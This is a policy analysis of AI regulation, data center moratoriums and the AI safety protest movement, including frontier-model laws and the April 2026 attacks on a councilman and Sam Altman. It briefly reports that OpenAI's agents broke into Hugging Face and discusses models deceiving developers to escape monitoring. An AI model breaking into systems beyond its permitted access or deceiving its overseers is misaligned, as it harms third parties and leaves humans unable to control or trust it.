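A ban on a particular use of AI applies to the people who sell or operate AI for that purpose. To comply with the EU's ban on nudify apps, the developer of a general-purpose tool has to build and test filters. The developer can use similar methods to block requests for help with biological weapons.

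But filters are designed to stop people from misusing a model, and they do less about a model that pursues a goal its developer never intended. Existing laws against unauthorized computer access did not stop OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face.

Legislators also have to name a use to ban it, which is difficult for a general-purpose model because its developer may discover its abilities only after training. The EU AI Act exempts most research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so its list of prohibited uses would not stop a company from training a dangerous model.

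### Disclosure, audits and incident reports

The laws that come closest to catching a dangerous model early were written specifically for frontier models. They measure a model's size by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was the strictest. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and the ability to shut the model down completely. The developer would then have had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or cyberattacks costing at least $500 million. If the risk was unreasonable, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing.

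A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mostly on disclosure. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a company that breaks its plan. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the company writes the plan and may revise it.

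New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version that dropped the ban and was modeled largely on SB 53.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a term that covers serious effects on fundamental rights as well as on public safety. The EU's law therefore comes closest of the four to addressing present-day harms and longer-term risks together.

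| | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU rules for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations, costing over $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Similar to SB 53 | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Before training | Safety plan, security and a means of shutdown | No approval needed | No approval needed | Notice to the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold |
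| Before release | Tests; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Published report on the model and its risks | Similar to SB 53 | Tests, and measures to reduce the risks |
| Internal use | Covered, except for training and testing | Regular summaries of catastrophic risk for the state | Similar to SB 53 | Mostly exempt if purely internal |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
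| Highest fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

SB 1047 would also have required a yearly audit by an outside firm, while SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators. SB 53's maximum fine equals 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the law's main duties, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's revenue. Neither California nor New York can stop a release merely because a company's report describes a serious risk. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but normally only after the model has reached the European market.

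SB 53's duty to report incidents also has a gap. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident when it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only outside a test designed to provoke deception and only if it makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which injured nobody, might therefore not qualify.

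SB 53 also covers different companies from SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, which was written for present harms. SB 243 requires reports from anyone running a companion chatbot, even on a small model, but not from a laboratory that keeps a powerful model to itself. SB 53 covers that laboratory but most likely not a small chatbot company, so neither law's reporting requirement could replace the other's.

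Disclosure also addresses some of the complaints about data centers. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* says secrecy encourages speculation that companies care little for the communities where they build. An annual report on water use would help those communities, but it would not provide any information about the models trained in a data center.

### Limits on computing power

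A limit on computing power can apply to the owner of a data center or the developer that trains a model there. It can take effect before the model exists, which none of the other rules does reliably. Because the limit restricts every large model, regulators don't need to know which one is dangerous, but it also delays safe models.

Two bills in Congress take this approach. Heffernan (2026), in *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, strongly opposes both but describes their terms in detail. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide. It would cover sites of more than 20 megawatts built for dense computing, and sites that develop or run AI models at scale.

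The construction freeze would end only when Congress had passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, protecting electricity customers, guaranteeing union jobs and giving communities a veto. These conditions cover both present and future risks.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would halt all training and modification of AI systems that used at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had issued safety rules. It would also ban superhuman AI permanently. As of early November, neither chamber's version had received a hearing.

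Any fixed computing threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations while using an eighth as many. The threshold would have to fall at the same rate to keep covering equally capable models.

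The four kinds of rule compare as follows.

| Kind of rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | Would it catch a dangerous model before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for injury | Makers, sellers and anyone else responsible for the harm | Usually after an injury | No, but the prospect of paying may make developers more careful |
| Bans on uses | People who sell or operate AI for a prohibited purpose | At sale or use | Only if the danger is a prohibited use and the developer tests for it |
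| Disclosure, audits and incident reports | In the frontier laws, developers of very large models | Before release and after incidents | It might reveal the danger; SB 1047 would also have banned the release |
| Limits on computing power | Data center owners or developers | Before construction or training | It could prevent or delay the model without showing that it is dangerous |

### How far a state data center ban would delay AI

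The limits on computing that US governments have imposed are local and state pauses on data center construction. Masley, who also worries about advanced AI, doubts that these pauses help. He cites an estimate by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in one state would probably delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody built the blocked data centers elsewhere.

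That seems hard to square with SemiAnalysis's forecast, reported by Curi, that Texas will supply 41 percent of new US capacity in 2028. If progress depended entirely on new US capacity, losing 41 percent of a year's additions would cost about 150 days. A more realistic estimate multiplies the length of the ban by four shares:

1. the state's share of new US capacity;
2. the share of that capacity that the ban actually stops;
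3. the share that would have gone to training and research instead of everyday use;
4. the share that developers don't build somewhere else.

Each row of the table applies one more of these shares and keeps the assumptions above it. The table illustrates how a figure like Narayanan's could arise and is not his own calculation. The average state's share is 2 percent because there are 50 states. The 16 percent figure is the share of expected national capacity that still needs approval, according to Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026). The last two rows use round numbers chosen for the example.

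| Assumption added | Average state (2%) | Texas (41%) |
|---|---|---|
| The ban stops all new capacity, and all of it would have advanced AI | 7 days | 150 days |
| Only 16 percent still needs approval | 28 hours | 24 days |
| A quarter would have gone to training and research | 7 hours | 6 days |
| Developers build half of it elsewhere | 3.5 hours | 3 days |

Assuming no relocation, the estimate for the average state is seven hours, which is within Narayanan's range. The estimate for Texas is about 20 times higher, simply because Texas builds so much more. The remaining assumptions reduce the Texas estimate from five months to a few days, so they account for most of the apparent conflict.

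#### How much a pause would stop

Even the 41 percent figure is uncertain. Heffernan reports SemiAnalysis's figure for Texas as nearly 30 percent and cites a Wells Fargo estimate of 27 percent of planned national capacity. If the share were 30 percent, every Texas figure in the table would fall by about a quarter.

The assumption that a ban stops 16 percent of capacity probably understates the effect in Texas. The state's environmental agency resumed issuing data center permits on 17 November, but Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a moratorium that would stop them again in January. She has indicated that it would spare projects that already have permits. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites figures from the research firm Modo Energy, which counted 25 gigawatts under construction, 4.6 gigawatts with permits and 90 gigawatts at an earlier stage.

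Rystad Energy expects a new pause to affect most of the Texas projects in its forecast, but estimates that a pause lasting until September 2027 would delay only about 3 gigawatts. The firm expects about 72 gigawatts of new capacity nationwide in 2027 and 2028, so 3 gigawatts is roughly one month of national construction. If a quarter of the delayed capacity would have gone to training and research, progress would slip by about a week, close to the six days in the table. Another year of pauses would leave the country with 170 gigawatts at the end of 2029 instead of 177.

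Some reports give much larger figures because they count everything a pause might affect. The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms* says that Abbott's pause put about 50 gigawatts at risk of delay, almost a fifth of a 253-gigawatt national pipeline. But developers announce far more than they build. Rystad Energy expects only 121 of the 300 gigawatts announced for 2027 to 2030 to be completed in those years.

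Forecasters also disagree about how much construction has already begun, and therefore about how much a pause could still stop. Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts expected in 2026 were under construction. SemiAnalysis, which uses satellite images, found more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the two largest cloud companies alone.

New York's data center moratorium provides a check on Narayanan's figure. *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* (Getlen, 2026) cites data that put the state at about a tenth of Texas's planned capacity. The pause delays 0.8 gigawatts, according to SemiAnalysis's estimate in Tom's Hardware, which is about a week of the construction expected nationwide in 2027. If a quarter of that capacity would have gone to training and research, the delay amounts to about two days of progress. That is several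 times Narayanan's figure but far less than the year the pause may last.

#### Relocation

Developers refused in one place can often build in another. *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy* argues that a few state bans would not affect AI progress because the computers' location matters little. Industries have often left states like New York for states like Texas. Moving becomes harder if Texas also restricts construction, especially if Ohio and Georgia do the same.

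*The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that stopping construction in the United States would move it elsewhere without reducing the total, and that more chips in the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia would be worse for safety. But moving a data center abroad could still delay its opening, because the new site would need power, permits and sometimes export licenses.

#### Training and everyday use

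Masley estimates that companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of none that local opposition has blocked. Blocking one would matter much more than it appears to in the table, which treats all capacity as interchangeable. He expects most restrictions to make chatbots slower and more expensive for ordinary users while training continues. People would see less of what the technology can do, even as it improved.

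Companies don't have to divide their computing that way. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and training. At that ratio, the third row of the table would show about 20 hours for the average state and 17 days for Texas. A company short of capacity might also move chips from research to serving paying customers, so blocking a data center meant for chatbots could still slow the next model.

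A pause that applies only to sites above 20 or 50 megawatts could make frontier AI training harder to monitor by encouraging companies to spread the work across smaller buildings. Masley considers it lucky that this training currently needs a few enormous sites that use a lot of power, since governments can see where it happens.

#### National limits and grid costs

Ordinary delays already hold up more construction than the pauses do. Rystad Energy finds that slow construction pushes nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year. An analyst at Modo Energy told Zeitlin that if Hinojosa exempts projects that already have permits, shortages of chips and other supplies will matter more than her moratorium.

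Rules meant to protect household electricity bills may also have a more lasting effect than temporary bans. For contracts signed from January 2027, Virginia will require large customers to commit for 14 years and provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or as much as $1.5 billion for a 1,000-megawatt site. Rystad Energy expects such rules to affect speculative projects most, and developers might never have finished those. A company that plans to train a frontier model and has billions of dollars to spend can meet the terms more easily.

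Masley would reconsider his view if the backlash led to a national moratorium combined with strict export controls. Sanders's bill comes close, since it would also ban exports of AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* agrees with Sanders that humans could lose control of AI but doubts that a temporary freeze would slow development much. Under the bill, existing data centers would keep running, and researchers could keep improving their methods on the chips they already have. To stop a dangerous model from being trained at an existing site, Congress would need a rule about training itself, such as the one in the superintelligence bill.

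## Whether a broad coalition helps or sidelines longer-term risks

Congress is unlikely to restrict the training of AI models unless enough voters or organized groups demand it. A few groups already demand this, but their protests rarely draw more than a few hundred people. Some campaigners therefore want to ally with the parents, workers and opponents of data centers who have already won concessions. Others fear that action on present-day harms will use up the attention or political will needed to address longer-term risks, an effect known as crowding out.

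### The groups that oppose frontier AI itself

PauseAI, founded by a Dutch software entrepreneur in May 2023, wants to halt the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Stop AI, which activists formed in California in 2024, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Some Stop AI members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, where police arrested three protesters in February 2025, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*.

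A newer group, Stop the AI Race, held its first march in San Francisco in March 2026. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the turnout at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to promise to pause if their rivals did too. In July, more than 200 people joined a march for an international halt that would also bind China, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

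Turnout did not grow after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that month. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that dozens of people marched on 17 September and asked San Francisco to declare an AI state of emergency. On 14 November, about 150 people rallied in San Francisco and about 100 in Paris, as part of protests in some 20 cities. La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* says the protesters wanted the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence, AI that surpasses human mental abilities.

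Local and labor causes mobilize far more people than AI safety marches do. The unions behind the 2023 Hollywood strikes represented about 11,500 writers and 160,000 performers. A petition against a data center in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures in early 2026. Strikes, petitions and marches are not directly comparable, since strikers defend their own income and signing a petition takes a minute. But a local politician has more to fear from 1,800 signatures in one town than from 150 marchers in a large city. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has suggested that AI safety crowds are small partly because people who understand the issue tend to dislike protesting.

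### The attacks of April 2026

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, while he and his 8-year-old son were inside. Gibson said there were at least 15 shots, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*. He had supported a $500 million data center in Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighborhood whose residents had protested it for months.

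The attacker left a note reading "No data centers". In *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*, Wu reports that police called the shooting "isolated" and "targeted" but gave no details of a suspect. The note suggests a motive but doesn't connect the attack to any of the residents' groups.

Four days later, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set fire to a gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building. Prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an Associated Press story. Prosecutors said his writings warned of "impending extinction" and threatened other AI executives.

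Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis and said his client had publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). In July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

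The evidence so far does not show that a shooting outside Altman's home two days after the fire had anything to do with AI, although some accounts count it as a third attack. Police arrested the two suspects for negligently firing a gun from a moving car, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, and reports found no link to Moreno-Gama.

Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. The group said he had no role in it and none of the messages explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute both condemned the attack. Stop AI had faced a similar problem in late 2025, when it expelled a co-founder who had allegedly assaulted a colleague, then warned the police and OpenAI that he might be dangerous. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack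 followed.

Outside these groups, reactions were more mixed. Transformer quotes Instagram and Reddit users who joked about or praised the firebombing, some under what appeared to be their full names. Such comments come only from people who chose to post, so they don't show how many people approved.

### How violence affects support

Research on other movements suggests that violence can harm a cause as a whole, although confrontational tactics sometimes help its moderates. The political scientist Omar Wasow (2020) studied Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests became slightly more Democratic. Violence started by protesters shifted public concern from civil rights toward law and order. He estimated that this violence moved 1.5 to 7.9 percent of white voters toward the Republicans in 1968.

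In experiments with 2,772 participants, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) found that people were more willing to support a moderate group after reading about a more extreme one in the same movement. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. The effect came from the extreme group's tactics, not its more radical aims.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* cites an example from Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest. The British group Insulate Britain blocked major roads, which made it unpopular. Rogers and her colleagues still credit the protests with drawing attention to home insulation, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. But she warns that violence can turn people against a whole movement.

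Blocking a road is very different from firebombing a home, so Insulate Britain is a poor guide to the effects of the April attacks. Moderates also benefit only if the public can tell them apart from the extremists, and opponents could use Moreno-Gama's forum messages to blur that distinction. If the attacks reduced support for restricting AI, the effect was too small or too brief to show in national polls. The share of Americans who thought AI was developing too fast was about the same in October 2026 as in February, though different pollsters asked the question.

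Campaigners draw opposite lessons from the attacks. Some blame warnings about AI, since a person who believes AI will soon kill everyone may think violence is justified. Transformer replies that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to comparable attacks on oil executives, and that political organizing gives angry people an alternative to violence. Both accounts are plausible, and there have been too few attacks to tell which is right.

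### The case for an alliance

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that people worried about AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that have votes. He thinks Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that organize will decide what the law contains. He expects concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers to bring people to protests, and he attributes all four concerns to a small set of unaccountable investors and executives.

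John Sherman, who runs a campaign group called the AI Risk Network, worries most about extinction but thinks campaigners will have to take "side roads" to that issue. He wants them to approach parents worried about chatbots and residents worried about data centers, and to recruit ordinary people who can speak to their own communities.

The main evidence for this strategy is the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, in which messages about jobs and children did best and messages about extinction did worst. Respondents saw four of 18 messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times, so they couldn't rate everything highly. Messages about children did well however they were worded. Extinction did slightly better among respondents aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

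The paper gives three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail to mobilize people. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Its authors work in advocacy and communications, and two belong to the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over AI.

In Social Change Lab's randomized trial of 3,467 British adults, extinction also ranked last at mobilizing people, with a score of 14. Environmental damage ranked first with 100, and job losses scored 58. The two studies differ on what mobilizes people most, perhaps because they used different methods in different countries.

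Neither result shows that people who protest about jobs or data centers will later support a law on frontier models, which the argument for an alliance depends on. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* also found an obstacle to getting people to protest about jobs in the first place. In its focus groups, people who worried about their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw a political solution.

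Supporters of an alliance also describe three ways hostility to AI could slow dangerous development without converting anyone to their view of extinction. Employees may be more willing to expose wrongdoing if they expect the public to thank them. Companies may try to improve their image by making promises that activists and investors can later hold them to. And opposition in city councils, legislatures and courts can slow development, because blocking something is usually easier than starting it.

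The third mechanism has the best evidence. Parents' groups and musicians helped to defeat the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in July 2025. Within six months, California and New York had enacted laws on frontier models that the ban could have kept them from enforcing. The campaigners wanted to protect children and singers' voices, but they also helped to protect the states' power to regulate catastrophic risks. However, blocking a bill is easier than passing a law on frontier models, because legislators have to agree on what to put in the law.

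### Whether a mass movement would keep its focus

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht warned that the founders of a popular movement would soon lose control of it. He thinks the full argument about losing control of AI is too complicated to mobilize large crowds, so organizers would have to draw on anger about jobs, the environment and technology companies. New members would then push for action on those issues, and politicians could satisfy them with a measure that did little about the most dangerous systems.

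He also thinks a mass movement would be too slow to change its demands. Supporters tend to commit to a specific demand and treat a change as betrayal, but the right policy for AI keeps changing with the technology. For example, a movement built in 2023 around pausing at the level of GPT-4 would now have an unworkable goal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but nobody can observe the risk of extinction falling that way.

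The recent protests are partial evidence against Leicht. Between March and November 2026, Stop the AI Race went from asking companies for pledges to asking governments for a treaty, with no sign of a split. But a few hundred activists who agree on the danger can change their demands more easily than a coalition of unions, parents and neighborhood groups.

Felix de Simone of PauseAI US says the group welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions, so the coalition shares a narrow set of demands despite its members' varied motives. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes how this worked at a London march in February 2026. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions on AI. Illustrators worried about their work and environmentalists worried about water marched with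 people who feared extinction, and PauseAI's chief executive told them they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

About 300 people joined the coalition's February march in London, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. The coalition may have increased turnout, but AI was also in the news much more. In November, hundreds joined another London march, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, which names PauseAI's British branch as the organizer and quotes marchers who feared superintelligence. A broad coalition may therefore help less than the February march suggested.

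Agreeing to "slow down" also doesn't settle the hardest choices. An illustrator who wants payment for training data might accept a licensing deal that lets training continue, but someone who fears human extinction would gain nothing from it. Rogers points out that climate campaigners disagree about tactics but share the goal of limiting warming, while opponents of AI have no equivalent shared goal.

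### Whether it would cost experts their credibility

Leicht's other objection is about how politicians interpret public support. A legislator who receives a few thousand calls about AI takes them as a sign of what many more voters think. If the callers turn out to belong to a movement that wealthy donors built, the calls are weaker evidence of wider opinion, and the legislator may start to doubt genuine complaints too. Leicht thinks the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws partly because the opposition was visibly spontaneous.

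The investor Marc Andreessen has already described efforts to publicize AI risks as propaganda paid for with "dark money". Transformer replies that the older approach of private meetings between experts and officials also caused suspicion, since outsiders couldn't tell who was influencing policy or why. The industry's own super PACs have far more money than the campaigners, but Leicht argues that safety advocates have more to lose because they rely on being trusted.

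Sherman's brief job at the Center for AI Safety illustrates the danger. The center hired him to lead its public outreach and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut them down. Whatever he meant, an organization that relies on scientists' reputations could not easily keep a spokesman who had said this.

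Leicht recommends narrow groups that each speak for a real constituency, such as young people, artists or workers. He praises Encode, a youth organization that has campaigned against AI-made child abuse material. McCoy wants to work with much the same constituencies, so the two disagree mainly about whether these groups should form one movement with the people who fear extinction, or stay separate and cooperate on particular bills. Keeping the groups separate would protect each from the others' scandals, but it would also give legislators less reason to connect a vote against deepfakes with a vote on frontier models.

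### Whether a moratorium uses up political will

Masley makes the most specific argument for crowding out. He imagines one candidate who wants strict rules for AI companies and another who wants to ban data centers, and suspects that voters would see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who had supported a moratorium would then get credit for doing "something about AI", and voters might consider a second bill, on frontier models, unnecessary. Masley is unsure about this worry and accepts that the public might get both policies.

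He also thinks the backlash misleads people about AI. Someone who believes that chatbots waste enormous amounts of water for no benefit will find it hard to accept that AI is becoming dangerously capable. If safety campaigners repeated false claims about water to win allies, they would lose the trust they need for their own, stranger-sounding warnings. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, also fears that an alliance would be "overwhelmed" by people who understand the problem poorly.

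*AI populism's warning shots* (2026) accepts that moratoriums may only move construction elsewhere but argues that this is beside the point for their supporters. Most of them know nobody at an AI company and have no say in what it builds, so they use the leverage they have, which is often only a local permit. This explains why telling residents that a moratorium is ineffective rarely persuades them, but it doesn't answer Masley's worry about what politicians do next.

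A moratorium on data centers can be written to keep pressure on politicians to regulate AI itself. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, for example, would lift its freeze only after Congress had also regulated AI products. Most local moratoriums contain no such condition. In February 2026, Sanders met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at their Berkeley research institute. At least one leading opponent of data centers has therefore moved closer to people who warn that AI could cause human extinction.

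### Checking the predictions

If moratoriums crowd out laws on frontier models, states that adopt a moratorium should be less likely to pass a frontier law. New York has both. California has a frontier law but no statewide pause, and Texas ordered a pause but has no frontier law. Three states are too few to establish a pattern, and a legislature that is active on one AI issue may be active on all of them.

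The order of events further weakens the comparison. California and New York enacted their frontier laws in 2025, before any state paused data centers, so the pauses could not have hindered their passage. New York's pause also can't explain why its law was weakened, because Governor Kathy Hochul had weakened it months earlier. What these states do next would be a fairer test. If New York's legislators argue about electricity rates in the 2027 session and ignore proposals to strengthen the RAISE Act, Masley's worry will look better founded.

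If a broad coalition crowds out longer-term risks, we would also expect candidates who won on data centers in 2026 to drop those risks. None of Gina Hinojosa's conditions for lifting a moratorium in Texas concerns AI models. That fits the prediction, but she had never taken up longer-term risks, and a governor has more power over permits than over how OpenAI trains a model. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned extinction in his victory speech, which goes against the prediction, though a politician risks little by including such a line in a speech.

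The Washington Post found that candidates who discussed AI policy mostly discussed data centers. This is also weak evidence, because data centers may have displaced other AI issues, or these candidates might otherwise have said nothing about AI. A useful test would compare the votes and bills, from January 2027, of winners who campaigned on data centers with those of similar members of the same party who did not. It should also record what each of them had said about frontier models before the campaign, because otherwise it could not show whether anyone had dropped the subject.

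#### The superintelligence statement and party division

A broad coalition has at least agreed on a demand about longer-term risk. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The first signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people later added their names.

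The statement didn't mention data centers, copyright or jobs, so the signatories did not have to trade one cause for another. This counts against the idea that a popular coalition must drop extinction risk to stay together. But signing commits people to little, and the statement leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus and how a government would enforce the ban. Leicht expects a movement to handle these details badly.

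Party division could undo such agreement. De Simone points to climate change, which became a partisan issue in the United States as the climate movement grew, and says campaigners must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

So far the parties seem further apart on extinction than on data centers, with more Democrats than Republicans rating extinction a high risk. Safety campaigners therefore have a reason to want allies whose cause still appeals to Republicans, but those allies may not want to take on a more divisive issue. The parties are far from completely divided, since Trump himself signed the voluntary accord on superintelligence and agreed to talks with China on the subject.

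### The precedent of nuclear power

Opponents of nuclear power also combined local complaints with fear of catastrophe. In the early 1970s, residents who opposed particular American reactors worked with the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose members doubted that emergency cooling systems would work. These systems are meant to flood a reactor with water if its normal cooling fails, so that the fuel doesn't melt. The residents had the right to take part in licensing hearings, and the scientists knew which questions to ask.

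Their challenges helped push the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, into holding national hearings in 1972. About 60 groups took part together. The hearings brought out doubts among the commission's own experts, and at the end of 1973 it tightened its rules, partly by lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Local opposition gave the scientists a forum where officials had to answer them, so it did not crowd out the technical safety problem.

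The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt (1986) compared opponents of nuclear power in the United States, France, Sweden and West Germany. He argued that their results depended less on how many people objected than on whether their country's political institutions gave them an effective way to object. American and West German opponents could delay construction through licensing procedures and courts, while French opponents had few such openings and the state kept building.

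A 1976 California law is closer to the data center moratoriums. It barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. Federal law reserved radiation safety for the federal government, but the Supreme Court upheld the California law in 1983 because the state had justified it on economic grounds. The law stopped new plants in California, including any with safer designs, but half a century later the United States still has no permanent repository for the waste. Sanders's freeze could end the same way, with no new data centers and no law on AI models.

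The earlier alliance over nuclear power had an advantage. Neighbors and safety experts both wanted officials to examine the reactor, because a meltdown would have harmed the people living next to it first. A dangerous AI model, however, threatens people near the data center no more than anyone else, and a permit hearing about noise and water gives them no right to ask what models the computers will train. To repeat the success of 1973, safety campaigners would first have to persuade a state to include that question on the permit application.
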